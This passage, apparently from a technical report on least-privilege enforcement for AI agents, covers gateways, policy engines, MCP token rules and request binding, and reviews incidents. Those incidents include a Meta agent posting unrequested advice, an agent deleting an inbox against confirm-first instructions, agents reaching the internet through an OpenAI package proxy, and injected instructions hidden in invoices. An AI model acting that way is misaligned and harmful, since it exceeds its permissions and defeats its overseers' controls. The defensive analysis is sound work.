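Several headlines attributed the data exposure to the agent. Meta's spokesperson disputed this, telling The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" (quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*). In Meta's view, the engineer who acted on the answer should have known better or made other checks. The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot.

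Meta has a reason to blame a person rather than its product, but the press accounts also say that an employee, not the agent, carried out the advice. Meta's statement is less convincing about the agent, which acted beyond its task when it posted an answer that nobody had asked it to post. The bad advice may not fully explain the breach. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to it. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and a source cited in the same article knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

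The head of an AI safety company, quoted in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, said that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. A list of the agent's permissions would have shown only a harmless-looking ability to post on a forum. Its authority was greater than that, because its readers included people who could change access to sensitive systems. Requiring the engineer to approve the post might have caught the mistake, but only if the engineer could tell that the advice was wrong.

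In another case, the agent itself did the damage. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. According to NDTV, she said it deleted her entire inbox even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* says it "nearly" wiped out the inbox and ignored her instructions to stop. Either way, the agent had valid access to the messages, and an instruction to ask first was as weak a restraint as in Jing's tests.

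Evidence from Amazon is less clear. Futurism attributes at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, to faulty changes by an in-house AI coding tool, which in one case deleted an entire coding environment. Engadget says the tool's involvement in a 13-hour outage there was apparently coincidental.

### What operators can see

The people who run a service can often read everything that passes through it. For AI services this includes prompts, which may contain things users would not knowingly tell a stranger. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors who assess the quality of Meta's chatbot saw users' selfies and explicit photos. It also cited a 2019 Guardian report that Apple contractors regularly heard highly sensitive recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Both companies had given the contractors this access for quality control, so the reports show how much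 operators can see, but not that anyone used what they saw for anything else.

Access of this kind can also spread to people who were never meant to have it. In April 2026 Meta began tracking activity on its employees' work laptops to gather data for training AI models, in a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. In June a security failure exposed some of that data inside the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports, based on documents the magazine saw, that the exposed tables included full prompts, private conversations and performance data. The OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), an automatically generated summary, says the data was open to all staff and that Meta suspended the programme.

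These examples support the concern that operators have access to AI prompts and logs and that the controls on this access can fail. None is a documented case of an operator deliberately using prompts or logs for a private purpose.

Deliberate misuse would also be hard to recognise. Suppose an administrator in the accounts department opens the company's legal bills in the gateway's data store. The administrator may be repairing a faulty summary or may just be curious. The account, the document and the log entry are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would need a record of the reason, such as a fault report, and would have to check that it was genuine.

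More logging does not fully solve this, because logs also hold sensitive material. OpenAI advises companies to keep the references and decision details that a reviewer needs and to store as little of the underlying content as possible. For vendor A's invoice, the ledger could record INV_42, the amount, the decision and the time. A reviewer could trace the payment from that record, and the ledger would not contain a second copy of the invoice that another operator could read.

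### How error rates and reach combine

Even a very accurate component makes many mistakes if it makes enough decisions. Suppose a policy engine makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong. It will make ten mistakes a day on average, or 3,650 a year. A clerk who makes 100 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake about once every ten working days. The policy engine therefore makes 100 times as many mistakes a day as the clerk, even though its error rate is 100 times lower.

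Those ten mistakes matter more if nobody can undo them. If the engine wrongly refuses a payment, somebody can approve it the next day, though perhaps after the due date. The company may be able to recover a payment to the wrong account if it notices quickly. Nobody can take back an email that sends the legal bills to vendor A. Suppose nine of the ten daily errors are reversible and staff find and correct them within a day. The company then has about nine reversible errors outstanding at any time, however long the engine runs. The irreversible errors accumulate at one a day, reaching 365 after a year.

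The calculation so far assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong decision does not make the next more likely. The daily count then stays fairly close to ten and would exceed 20 on only about one day in 600. A company could employ enough people to deal with the usual number.

A bad update breaks this assumption because it affects every decision at once. If a faulty supplier list made every decision wrong for three hours, the engine would make 125,000 errors, as many as it would ordinarily make in 34 years. Testing the engine beforehand on a large sample of decisions would not reveal this risk, because the test would use the correct list.

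Spare machines do not help much either, because a file that crashes one machine will crash any other that runs the same software and loads the same file. Spares help more when failures are independent. Two machines that each fail for one hour in 1,000 will then both be down for about one hour in a million. Cloudflare had machines in hundreds of cities, but all of them received the bad file. Its proxy came in two versions, and neither was a working alternative, since one crashed and the other produced useless scores.

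Less than three weeks later, on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had another outage of this kind. A change to a security tool made 28% of the applications behind its network unavailable for about 25 minutes. *Code Orange*, the repair plan that followed, identified a cause common to both outages. Cloudflare released new software in stages, checking the results at each stage, but it sent configuration changes, such as the feature file, everywhere at once.

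Releasing changes in stages limits the damage. If the faulty supplier list first went to machines handling 1% of decisions, and monitoring caught the problem within ten minutes, the engine would make about 70 wrong decisions instead of 125,000. Cloudflare finished building such a system in 2026, according to its closing post on the *Code Orange* plan. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and the system automatically reverses those that cause trouble. Where possible, a service that receives a file it cannot use keeps running on the last good one. By Cloudflare's own assessment, the November change would now affect only a small share of traffic, which follows directly from how staged release works.

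Staged release delays urgent changes. Cloudflare refreshed its feature file every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly, and the December change was part of an effort to protect customers from a newly found flaw in widely used software. An enforcement architecture also has to make urgent changes. When someone steals a credential, the company wants every machine to stop accepting it immediately, but a release that begins with 1% of machines leaves the credential working on the other 99%.

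Monitoring also detects crashes more easily than plausible mistakes. A supplier list with an outdated bank account for vendor A loads without errors. The policy engine approves the payment, the executor makes it, and the company may learn of the problem only when vendor A complains that the money hasn't arrived. By then the faulty list may have reached every machine. Restoring the previous list would prevent further wrong payments but wouldn't recover the money already sent.

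## What protection is lost when a trusted component is taken over?

An attacker who takes over a trusted component can do everything the component could. How much protection remains depends on the other components. Published designs rarely address this, because most offer guarantees whose proofs assume that no takeover happens.

### Guarantees with a condition attached

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) considers agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. At each handover, software outside the models gives the receiving agent only the permissions that the sender already has and the receiver's role allows. The software also keeps a budget for potential damage, and each agent in the chain inherits only what remains of it. Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach never grow at a handover. If the accounts agent asks a helper to read vendor A's invoice and an attacker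 takes over the helper, the attacker can reach only what the helper could.

The proof relies on the identity provider, policy engine, gateway, approval service and audit log. Muruaga writes that the "adversary cannot compromise this infrastructure" and lists preventing this among the design's non-goals. Muruaga also tells designers to "assume breach", but that advice covers only agents and their tools. An attacker who took over the software that works out each agent's permissions could grant any agent any permission, and the theorem would no longer apply.

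Liu and colleagues likewise trust the services that compile, check and approve each task in their architecture. They accept that losing any one of these services would defeat the whole boundary, and say that the services' security is "assumed rather than argued here". Their design calls for some precautions, such as running several copies of the control services and having an independent service confirm which software each machine runs. But their experiment only compared a small program's decisions with a specification, over 1,024 artificial combinations of faults. The program ran as a single process, so the experiment could not show what happens when an attacker controls only one service.

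The proof's premises are stated openly, but they don't establish how likely a takeover is or how much protection would survive one. Muruaga's tests insert the attacker's command directly into the agent's series of tool calls, as if the attacker had already manipulated the model into issuing it. This is a demanding test of the permissions, but the attacker never controls the services that enforce them.

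### Losing one component at a time

In an appendix on SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid list which guarantees fail when an attacker controls each component. They derived these failures from the design without testing them experimentally. They focus mostly on what is lost, but how the design divides access also shows what protection would remain. Vendor A's invoice can serve as an example.

The design is meant to withstand a takeover of the agent runtime. The attacker cannot open protected documents or pay anyone without approval, but does see the gateway's short summaries. To measure how much the summaries reveal, Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive detail. In 87 pairs the two summaries were identical, so an attacker could not tell the inputs apart. These included pairs that differed only in a bank account number or an email address. The summaries differed in the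 other 35 pairs, for example when the name of the other party to a payment changed. An attacker would therefore learn that the company owes vendor A $4,200, but not vendor A's account number. Ma and Schmid warn that the result describes their sample and is not a worst case.

An attacker who takes over the gateway can read the invoice, the legal bills and every other document that passes through it. The attacker can also write a thief's name and account into the payment request, and request binding then ties the approval to those false details. The attacker still cannot call the bank directly, and the payment must still satisfy the policy engine and the finance manager. The policy engine will reject the thief's account if it has its own list of suppliers' bank accounts, but it cannot detect the false account if it depends on the gateway for that information.

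The harm from a compromised data store depends largely on whether the attacker can change its contents or only read them. Read access exposes the documents but does not affect payments. An attacker who can write to the store could replace the account number behind INV_42 after everyone has approved the payment, and alter the version label that would have revealed the change. Ma and Schmid note that separate protection could prevent this. For example, the executor could check the invoice against a fingerprint that another component keeps.

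A hostile policy engine can approve requests that the rules forbid and read every request it receives. But it has no bank credentials or raw documents, and the executor acts only when a request arrives, so the attacker would also need some influence over the agent, perhaps through a doctored invoice. Even then, the executor would enforce the list that comes with each reference ID, which names the outside destinations that may receive its contents. If the legal bills may go only to the company's lawyers, the executor will refuse to send them to vendor A, even if the policy engine approves. The $1,000 threshold would give no such protection if the policy engine alone decides which payments need the finance manager's consent.

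Ma and Schmid also describe an optional version that splits the policy engine between two servers, so that neither sees a complete request. This protects the company from a server operator who only reads the data, but not from an intruder, because a hostile server can submit false results that pass the authenticity check even when the other server is honest. Taking over either server would therefore undermine approvals. If each had an independent 1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1.99%.

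An attacker who controls the executor can make payments without a proposal, approval or confirmation, because the executor holds the bank credentials. Only the bank's own limits can stop the attacker from emptying the account. The executor also looks up protected data when it carries out an action, so the attacker may be able to read some documents as well. If the ledger depends on the executor to report payments, the attacker's payments will be missing from it, and the company may first learn of them from its bank statement.

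Taking over the executor does the most damage where actions are concerned, because nothing checks a payment after the executor does. An attacker who controls any other single component must still get a request past the executor, and usually past another check too. Taking over the gateway is the worst for secrets, because the gateway handles every document before anything has been hidden, including documents that never lead to an action, such as legal bills that the agent only summarises. An attacker who controls the gateway can also keep fetching new documents, whereas the data store holds only those already collected.

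### LiteLLM, a gateway with many providers' keys

LiteLLM is open-source software that passes requests from applications to language model providers. A business can run it as a central gateway that stores the keys for all its providers, or use it as a library inside a program that supplies a key with each request. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that the central gateway is the more valuable target because an attacker who takes it over gets all the keys. In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through another trusted program, a security scanner called Trivy.

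1. In late February, an attacker stole a credential from the Trivy project. Its developer, Aqua Security, started replacing credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have obtained some of the new ones.
2. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to tamper with the version of Trivy that runs in automated software builds. The altered scanner collected secrets and then carried out its normal scan, so its output looked as it always had.
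3. LiteLLM's build process ran the altered scanner. The scanner took the token with which LiteLLM published its releases on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.
4. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 13 minutes apart. Both collected credentials from the machines that ran them. The second did so whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.
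5. A programming error in the malicious code overloaded machines, which led a researcher to discover it. PyPI then blocked both versions.

Besides the keys to language models, the malicious code searched for cloud logins, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It could read whatever the account it ran under could read, which is the usual problem with ambient authority. The route it took also shows how far a trusted computing base can extend. A company might have listed LiteLLM as a trusted component, but probably would not have thought of a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. SecureClaw's four trusted components would likewise depend on their own build tools.

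Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Trend Micro gives about three hours. PyPI runs the registry, and its count of over 119,000 downloads supports its figure. At LiteLLM's average rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version.

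Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) quotes FBI official Brett Leatherman's estimate of the damage from the wider campaign, written soon after the attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports later estimates from the security companies Hudson Rock and CloudSEK.

| Who made the estimate | Figure | What it counts |
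|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Over 119,000 | Downloads of the malicious versions |
| Leatherman, in Infosecurity Magazine | "Likely thousands" | Computing environments from which credentials were stolen |
| Hudson Rock, in Help Net Security | 2,488 | Corporate domains linked to a 153 GB archive of stolen data |
| CloudSEK, in Help Net Security | Close to 2,500 | Exposed organisations |

These figures are compatible because they count different things. Automated builds often download the same package many times, so downloads far outnumber the organisations behind them. A company's presence in the stolen archive suggests that attackers obtained data connected with it, but does not show that anybody used that data. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen credentials successfully.

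LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. At the end of March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced isolated build environments and stronger checks. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release. Even so, LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version on 21 October.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. In May a master key for an internal system ended up in a public code repository. Staff noticed and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to obtain the credentials of an owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then those of two engineers. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve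 it. The attacker used one stolen credential to start the release and another to approve it.

The signature on the malicious version was genuine. It correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had built the software, so users who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The requirement for two engineers failed because the attacker could get both credentials through a single system.

### A package proxy at OpenAI

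OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments that often need to install software packages. To avoid connecting these environments directly to public registries, OpenAI ran an internal package proxy that fetched packages for them. The proxy was allowed to connect to outside systems, and during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 it became an unintended route to the internet for the agents being tested. The incident ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

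The test environments had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach whatever the proxy could reach. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a new architecture that accounts for the possible takeover of any single workload, service or machine. Muruaga and Liu and colleagues leave this possibility out of consideration for their enforcement services.

The network changes restrict outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations. They also cover indirect paths through shared services, cloud systems and private links. High-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies cached internet content. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages only if OpenAI approves each case. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits,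 and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own boundary. Several independent monitors check for attempts to bypass the restrictions.

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer. One layer of network controls surrounds the virtual machine, and the wider cluster runs another, so the code should stay contained if one fails. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. In early July, before the breach, it had already stopped giving new workloads a shared credential for the package proxy.

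The accounts department could likewise put its executor behind a separate firewall that allows connections only to the bank. An attacker who took over the executor could still misuse the bank credentials, but could not send the legal bills to an outside server, provided that the executor could not control the firewall.

OpenAI says there should be "minimal, if any" paths outward even if an entire cluster is compromised. For now this is a design goal, because OpenAI describes several of its changes as still under way and gives no test results for the new network boundaries.

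### The same reach without an intruder

Six days before the malicious releases in March, LiteLLM dealt with a leak that involved no attacker. Customers can add their own checks, called guardrails, to the gateway. If a guardrail returned an entire request, LiteLLM could copy the request into its logs along with any API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid service. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could then read the keys. The malicious code searched for the same kind of secret, and the gateway could expose keys in both cases because it already handled them.

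Ma and Schmid measured the effect of a comparable error by making their own gateway overlook some of the fields it should have protected. Protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios (3.6%) when the gateway missed 1% of those fields at random, and in 85 (17.1%) when it missed 20%. A hostile gateway could deliberately disclose all the protected values.

The most damage a component can do is the same whether the cause is an intruder, a deceptive caller or a fault, though the likelihood differs. An intruder will tend to look for the most damaging action available, whereas a fault may do something trivial. Limiting the component's access reduces the possible damage in all three cases, so it helps even a company that considers a break-in unlikely.

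Suppose the executor's credential can move $500,000, and each year there is a 1% chance of a takeover, a 4% chance of a serious misdirected payment and a 5% chance of a serious software error. If each event cost the full amount, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year. Perfect protection against takeovers would reduce it to $45,000. If the bank instead limited the credential to $20,000 in total, the expected loss would fall to $2,000, but the company would need another way to pay a genuine bill for $30,000.

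## How can a service be given only the authority one request needs?

A credential capped at $20,000 allows far more than paying vendor A's $4,200 invoice. Ideally, the executor would hold a credential that could pay that invoice once and do nothing else. No single mechanism achieves this, so designers combine several to control who can call the service, where a credential works, whose limits apply, and which exact request may go ahead.

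### An account for each service, a credential for each task

Services often share an account because it is quicker to set up. If the gateway and the executor both log in as "finance", the bank and the document store cannot tell them apart, and each service has the rights of both. With separate accounts, the bank can accept payments from the executor and refuse the gateway, and its records show which service called. For the same reason, Google advises Vertex AI customers to choose their own account for each agent.

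A separate account helps only if it has no more rights than the service needs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, gives two examples of excessive rights: a calendar integration with administrator rights over a whole workspace, and a database reader that can also write. Errico argues that even perfect checks on each action fail if the agent's identity has too much authority.

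The executor's account is also always active, so the executor could pay suppliers even when nobody has proposed a payment. Short-lived credentials remove this standing access. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway with a credential broker, a service that stores secrets. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the broker supplies it only after the gateway has allowed the call. An intruder on the agent's machine therefore finds no long-lived credentials there. But the broker holds all of these credentials, and Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design.

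Making a credential expire after five minutes instead of 90 days shortens the time a thief can use it. But a program that makes hundreds of calls a minute can still misuse the credential many times before it expires, so the credential also needs limits on where it works and what it permits there.

### Tokens that only one recipient accepts

Many online services handle such credentials with OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the user's password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which gives the program an access token. The token carries scopes, which are permissions such as "read files". Usually, anyone who holds the token can use it.

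The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. Its current version, dated 28 July 2026, requires the client (the program that calls tools for the agent) to state which tool server it wants a token for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. A token stolen from the company's invoice server is therefore useless at its document store. It still works at the invoice server until it expires, so the specification also recommends short token lifetimes. The restriction takes full effect only if the authorisation server supports it, and not all do.

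Suppose the invoice server needs a file from the document store to answer the clerk's request. The easy method is to forward the clerk's own token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough and explains what goes wrong:

- The document store may attribute the request to the wrong party in its log, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Limits that the invoice server places on its callers lose their force if a client can use the same token at the document store directly.
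- If several services accept one token, an attacker who breaks into any of them can use the tokens found there at the others.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) therefore forbids servers to "accept or transit" tokens meant for anyone else. The invoice server has to get a separate token from the document store's authorisation server.

Checking a token's recipient does not show whether the user approved the client holding it. The security guidance describes an attack on a proxy, a tool server that connects clients to an outside service and uses one fixed client ID with that service.

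1. A user approves the proxy in the normal way. The outside service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record that this client ID has consent.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives an address of the attacker's own for the reply, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks. The outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
4. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token at the proxy and can now act as the user.

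This is a confused deputy again, because the proxy uses the consent it received to serve a client that the user never approved. To prevent this, the proxy must keep its own record of the clients each user has approved, and ask the user to approve any new client before it contacts the outside service.

Many tool servers have no such protection, because MCP makes authorisation optional. *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), an article by the software vendor Waxell, cites a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues (a different paper from the one on stalled checkpoints). They found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55%, or about 3,230, offered tools without any login. Some of these may have had nothing to protect, so the number that needed a login and lacked one could be lower. The token rules don't cover tool servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and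 output. Under the specification, these servers take credentials from their environment, where other programs may be able to read them.

### Carrying the user's identity to the next service

Under the passthrough ban, the invoice server can either call the document store under its own account, which is ambient authority, or obtain a new token that still identifies the clerk.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) sets a standard for the second option, defining how a program presents one token to an authorisation server and receives another. Descope, a company that sells login software, describes two forms of this exchange. In impersonation, the invoice server presents only the clerk's token, and the new token looks like one issued directly to the clerk. In delegation, the server also presents its own token, and the new token can identify both the clerk and the server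 acting for the clerk, so an auditor can see which service made the request. The clerk's original token may also list who is allowed to exchange it, so an unlisted service that obtains the token cannot exchange it for another.

MCP does not specify which form a tool server should use. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a personal blog post from May, criticized the protocol for forbidding passthrough but leaving implementers to work out the alternative, and said that companies were improvising. The July security text still requires a separate token without prescribing how the server should preserve the user's identity in it.

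Several drafts try to fill the gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* argues that existing standards represent the acting party inconsistently, and proposes separate fields for the client, the person whose authority is in use and the party using it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, proposes tokens that carry the user's identity through a chain of services inside one organisation. The tokens are short-lived, and the draft asks designers to define each transaction's purpose as narrowly as they can. Both measures make a stolen token less useful. But *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a later IETF draft, says that the format does not yet carry enough information for fine control over agents. A company that builds on these drafts today may have to change its systems when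 the drafts change.

Muruaga points out that token exchange can list every party in a delegation chain without narrowing the permissions at each step. A token that identifies "the invoice server, acting for the clerk" may still allow everything the clerk can do.

### The overlap of everyone's limits

Delegation by intersection reduces permissions by letting a chain of parties do only what every party in it may do. If the clerk may pay up to $5,000, the agent up to $10,000 and the executor any sum, the chain may pay up to $5,000. Tallam says that existing policy engines tend to consider only one member of the chain, usually the most recent caller. In this example, checking only the agent's permissions would raise the limit to $10,000, and checking only the executor's would remove it.

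| Proposed payment | Only the executor's limit applies | Only the agent's limit applies | The overlap applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to vendor A | Passes | Refused | Refused |
| $8,000 to vendor A | Passes | Passes | Refused |
| $4,000 to vendor A, correct | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| $4,000 to a thief | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The overlap stops the clerk from using the agent or the executor to exceed the clerk's own limit. It cannot stop the $4,000 payment to the thief, because every party in the chain is allowed to pay $4,000 and the calculation does not include who should receive it. It also does not stop the agent from making that payment twice, unless there is a limit on the total.

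Muruaga extends the calculation beyond money. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. When one party delegates to another, the result is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When one party acts for another, it has only the permissions that both hold (∩) and must follow the prohibitions on either (∪). If the clerk may read invoices and legal bills, and the agent may read invoices and contracts, the agent can read only invoices when it works for the clerk. If the clerk's scope prohibits reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider, the prohibition also applies to the agent and any helper it calls.

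Tallam also drops any permission that has expired anywhere along the chain. Tallam traces the approach to macaroons, a type of credential to which a holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. The accounts agent could add "vendor A only" to a macaroon before giving it to a helper, and the helper could not use it for vendor B.

Limiting a service to the rights that both it and the user hold would have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing its own statistics. It would also stop the executor from writing to the ledger, because the clerk has no right to do so. Designers have to apply this limit only to what a component does on the user's behalf and give it a separate, narrow grant for its own housekeeping. They also have to keep the two kinds of authority apart, which Tymshare failed to do.

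The calculation also depends on identifying the right person at the start of the chain. In a shared chat channel, a stranger can write "I am the finance director, pay this now", and the model may treat the claim as true. Kodathala's gateway requires every message to be signed with a secret key that belongs to one user. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message in its session, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who signed that message, so the stranger's text carries no authority. But if the clerk properly asks the agent to read the doctored invoice, the hidden instruction runs with the clerk's permissions, and only the rules on what the clerk may do can limit it.

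### Binding the approval to one request

An approval to "pay suppliers up to $5,000" covers thousands of possible payments. Request binding narrows it to one. Ma and Schmid do this with a protocol called PREVIEW–COMMIT. In the preview, trusted services fix the wording of the request and decide whether to allow it. In the commit, the executor checks that decision and acts. For vendor A's invoice, the protocol would run as follows.

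1. The runtime proposes an action and its inputs, here to pay INV_42. The gateway adds the caller, the session and the context, which includes the payee, the amount and the version of the invoice.
2. The gateway writes all this in a fixed form, Canon(request). The same request must always produce exactly the same text, because the executor would otherwise reject a good payment when one program writes 4200 and another 4,200.00. Kodathala's gateway gets a fixed form by sorting the fields and removing the spaces between them.
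3. The gateway computes a digest, h = HMAC(k, Canon(request)). HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a secret key k into a short fingerprint. Altering one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can compute the right one without k, which only the trusted services hold.
4. The policy engine examines the whole request and issues a decision that is valid only for h.
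5. The executor computes the digest again from the request it has received, and compares the result with the digest in the decision. It also checks that the decision is recent and unused, that any confirmation from a person is valid, and that the data behind INV_42 may go to this destination.
6. If every check succeeds, the executor looks up the account details and pays. Otherwise it refuses and does nothing.

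Suppose the digest for paying vendor A begins with 7f3a. After the approval, a hostile runtime changes the recipient to a thief and sends the altered request to the executor with the old decision attached. The executor computes the digest of the request it received and gets one that begins with c81e. The decision covers only the 7f3a digest, so the executor refuses. The runtime cannot forge a decision for the new digest. It can submit the altered payment as a new proposal, but the policy engine will then examine a request that lists the thief as payee.

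The protection starts only at step 3, so it does not help against a doctored invoice, which puts the thief's details into the request before then.

The digest also covers only what the fixed form contains. Jing's early policy engine failed because its check left out file contents. Ma and Schmid include each object's version, so if the gateway replaces INV_42 with a corrected invoice, the old approval no longer applies.

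The checks on age and reuse stop failures that the digest cannot detect because the request is unchanged. If vendor A cancels an invoice on Wednesday, an approval from Monday should not allow its payment on Friday. An approval that works twice would pay vendor A twice, for a total of $8,400. Kodathala applies both checks to users' messages. The gateway rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds from the current time, and each message contains a nonce, a random value that the gateway accepts only once.

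To ensure that each approval is used only once, the company's executors need a shared list of used approvals. If two executors kept separate lists, each would accept the same approval once. The list must also survive a crash. It is safer to record an approval as used before paying the invoice. An executor that pays first may crash before recording the approval, then pay again when it restarts. If it records first, a crash may leave the invoice unpaid, but that is usually easier to fix than a double payment.

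### Letting the agent handle data it cannot read

Request binding controls actions, but the agent may read a secret before any action comes up for approval. It could then pass the secret to another agent or store it in memory without asking the executor. Ma and Schmid prevent this with reference IDs such as INV_42.

A real reference ID is a long, unpredictable value. One way to make it is to apply HMAC, with another secret key, to a fresh random number, the session and the object's name. The only way to get the invoice from the ID is to look up the ID in the protected data store. The ID is neither an encrypted copy of the invoice nor a hash of its contents, so an attacker with the ID and unlimited computing time learns nothing about the bank account.

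For each ID, the store records who may use it, in which session, until when, for which version of the document, and which outside destinations may receive the contents. The agent can copy INV_42 into its notes or give it to a helper without exposing the invoice. When the agent proposes sending INV_42 to the finance manager, the executor checks this record, then fetches the invoice and sends it without passing the text through the agent.

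A reference ID resembles a capability because it identifies an object and is hard to forge, but unlike a classic capability, it does not work for just anyone who presents it. The MCP guidance treats handles the same way. Handles are values a tool server uses to track a piece of work, such as a shopping basket. Under this guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should store the handle with the verified user's ID and reject it from anyone else, so that an attacker who guesses or steals it cannot use it.

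Reference IDs do not protect the facts in the gateway's summary, or any sensitive field that nobody has marked.

### What a gateway's approval cannot guarantee

Some harmful requests satisfy every rule. A policy that lets an agent pay suppliers also lets it pay the wrong supplier. On one benchmark, the few attacks that still succeeded against Ma and Schmid's system were of this type, and most involved a permitted kind of action directed at the wrong party. More detailed rules help, such as checking account numbers against the company's own list of suppliers, but they also cause false denials. In one of Kodathala's tests, the gateway refused a legitimate payment because it was the first to that recipient.

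Actions that are each permitted but harmful in sequence, such as reading the legal bills and then emailing vendor A, are harder to stop. Muruaga proposes that the gateway record what the agent has done in the session and refuse any action that would complete a prohibited combination. Muruaga proves that this works if the list of combinations is complete and the gateway admits actions one at a time. Without the second condition, two requests that arrive together would both pass, because neither would be in the record yet.

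A ban on combinations can also block harmless actions. Suppose the agent summarises a legal bill for the finance manager and later in the same session needs to email vendor A about a delivery date. A ban on reading confidential files and then emailing outsiders would block that email. The destination list attached to a reference ID is more precise, because it allows the email but keeps the legal bill out of it. However, the list covers only the protected contents, so the agent could still repeat what it learned from the summary.

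Errico would have the policy engine also consider the purpose of the session. Some actions would always be forbidden, while others would depend on context. For example, deleting database records is usually alarming, but it is correct if the user has just asked the agent to clear out test data. When the context is unclear, as when an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, the engine would postpone the action until somebody supplies more information. This is closer to how a careful colleague would decide, but it requires the engine to infer what the user meant. That is much harder to test than a spending limit, and it gives up some of the simplicity that Anderson wanted in a reference monitor.

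These rules work only if the agent has no other way to act. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to the gateway but left on their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without calling the gateway. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict and the runtime carries out the action, so the check works only if the runtime requests it. Operators can disable the overlapping tools, block the agent's other network connections and keep the credentials in the broker. When an action needs a credential, keeping it away from the agent is the most robust of these measures, because an agent that finds a route to the bank that operators forgot to block still cannot log in.

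### Task grants or stable roles

Granting a service only the authority a task needs requires knowing what the task needs. The clerk who says "deal with the new invoices" does not know which suppliers have written, and handling one invoice may turn out to require querying the supplier or checking an old contract.

In MCP, a client should begin with few scopes, or permissions, and request more as it needs them. If a tool server refuses a call for lack of permission, its reply should list the missing scopes, and the client can ask the authorisation server for a new token that includes them. Under the specification, the client combines the new scopes with the old ones so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. An accounts agent that starts with "read invoices", later needs "propose payments" and then needs "send email" ends up with a token for all three, although no single step needed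 more than one. If the server doesn't say at the outset which scopes it requires, the client requests every scope on the server's published list because, according to the guidance, a general-purpose client usually lacks the knowledge to choose. Servers should therefore keep that list to a bare minimum, according to the same guidance, which leaves the least-privilege decision to whoever wrote the server.

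An attacker can use the same process. A hidden line in an invoice may lead the agent to try to send an email. That attempt triggers a request for the email scope, and a busy clerk may click "allow".

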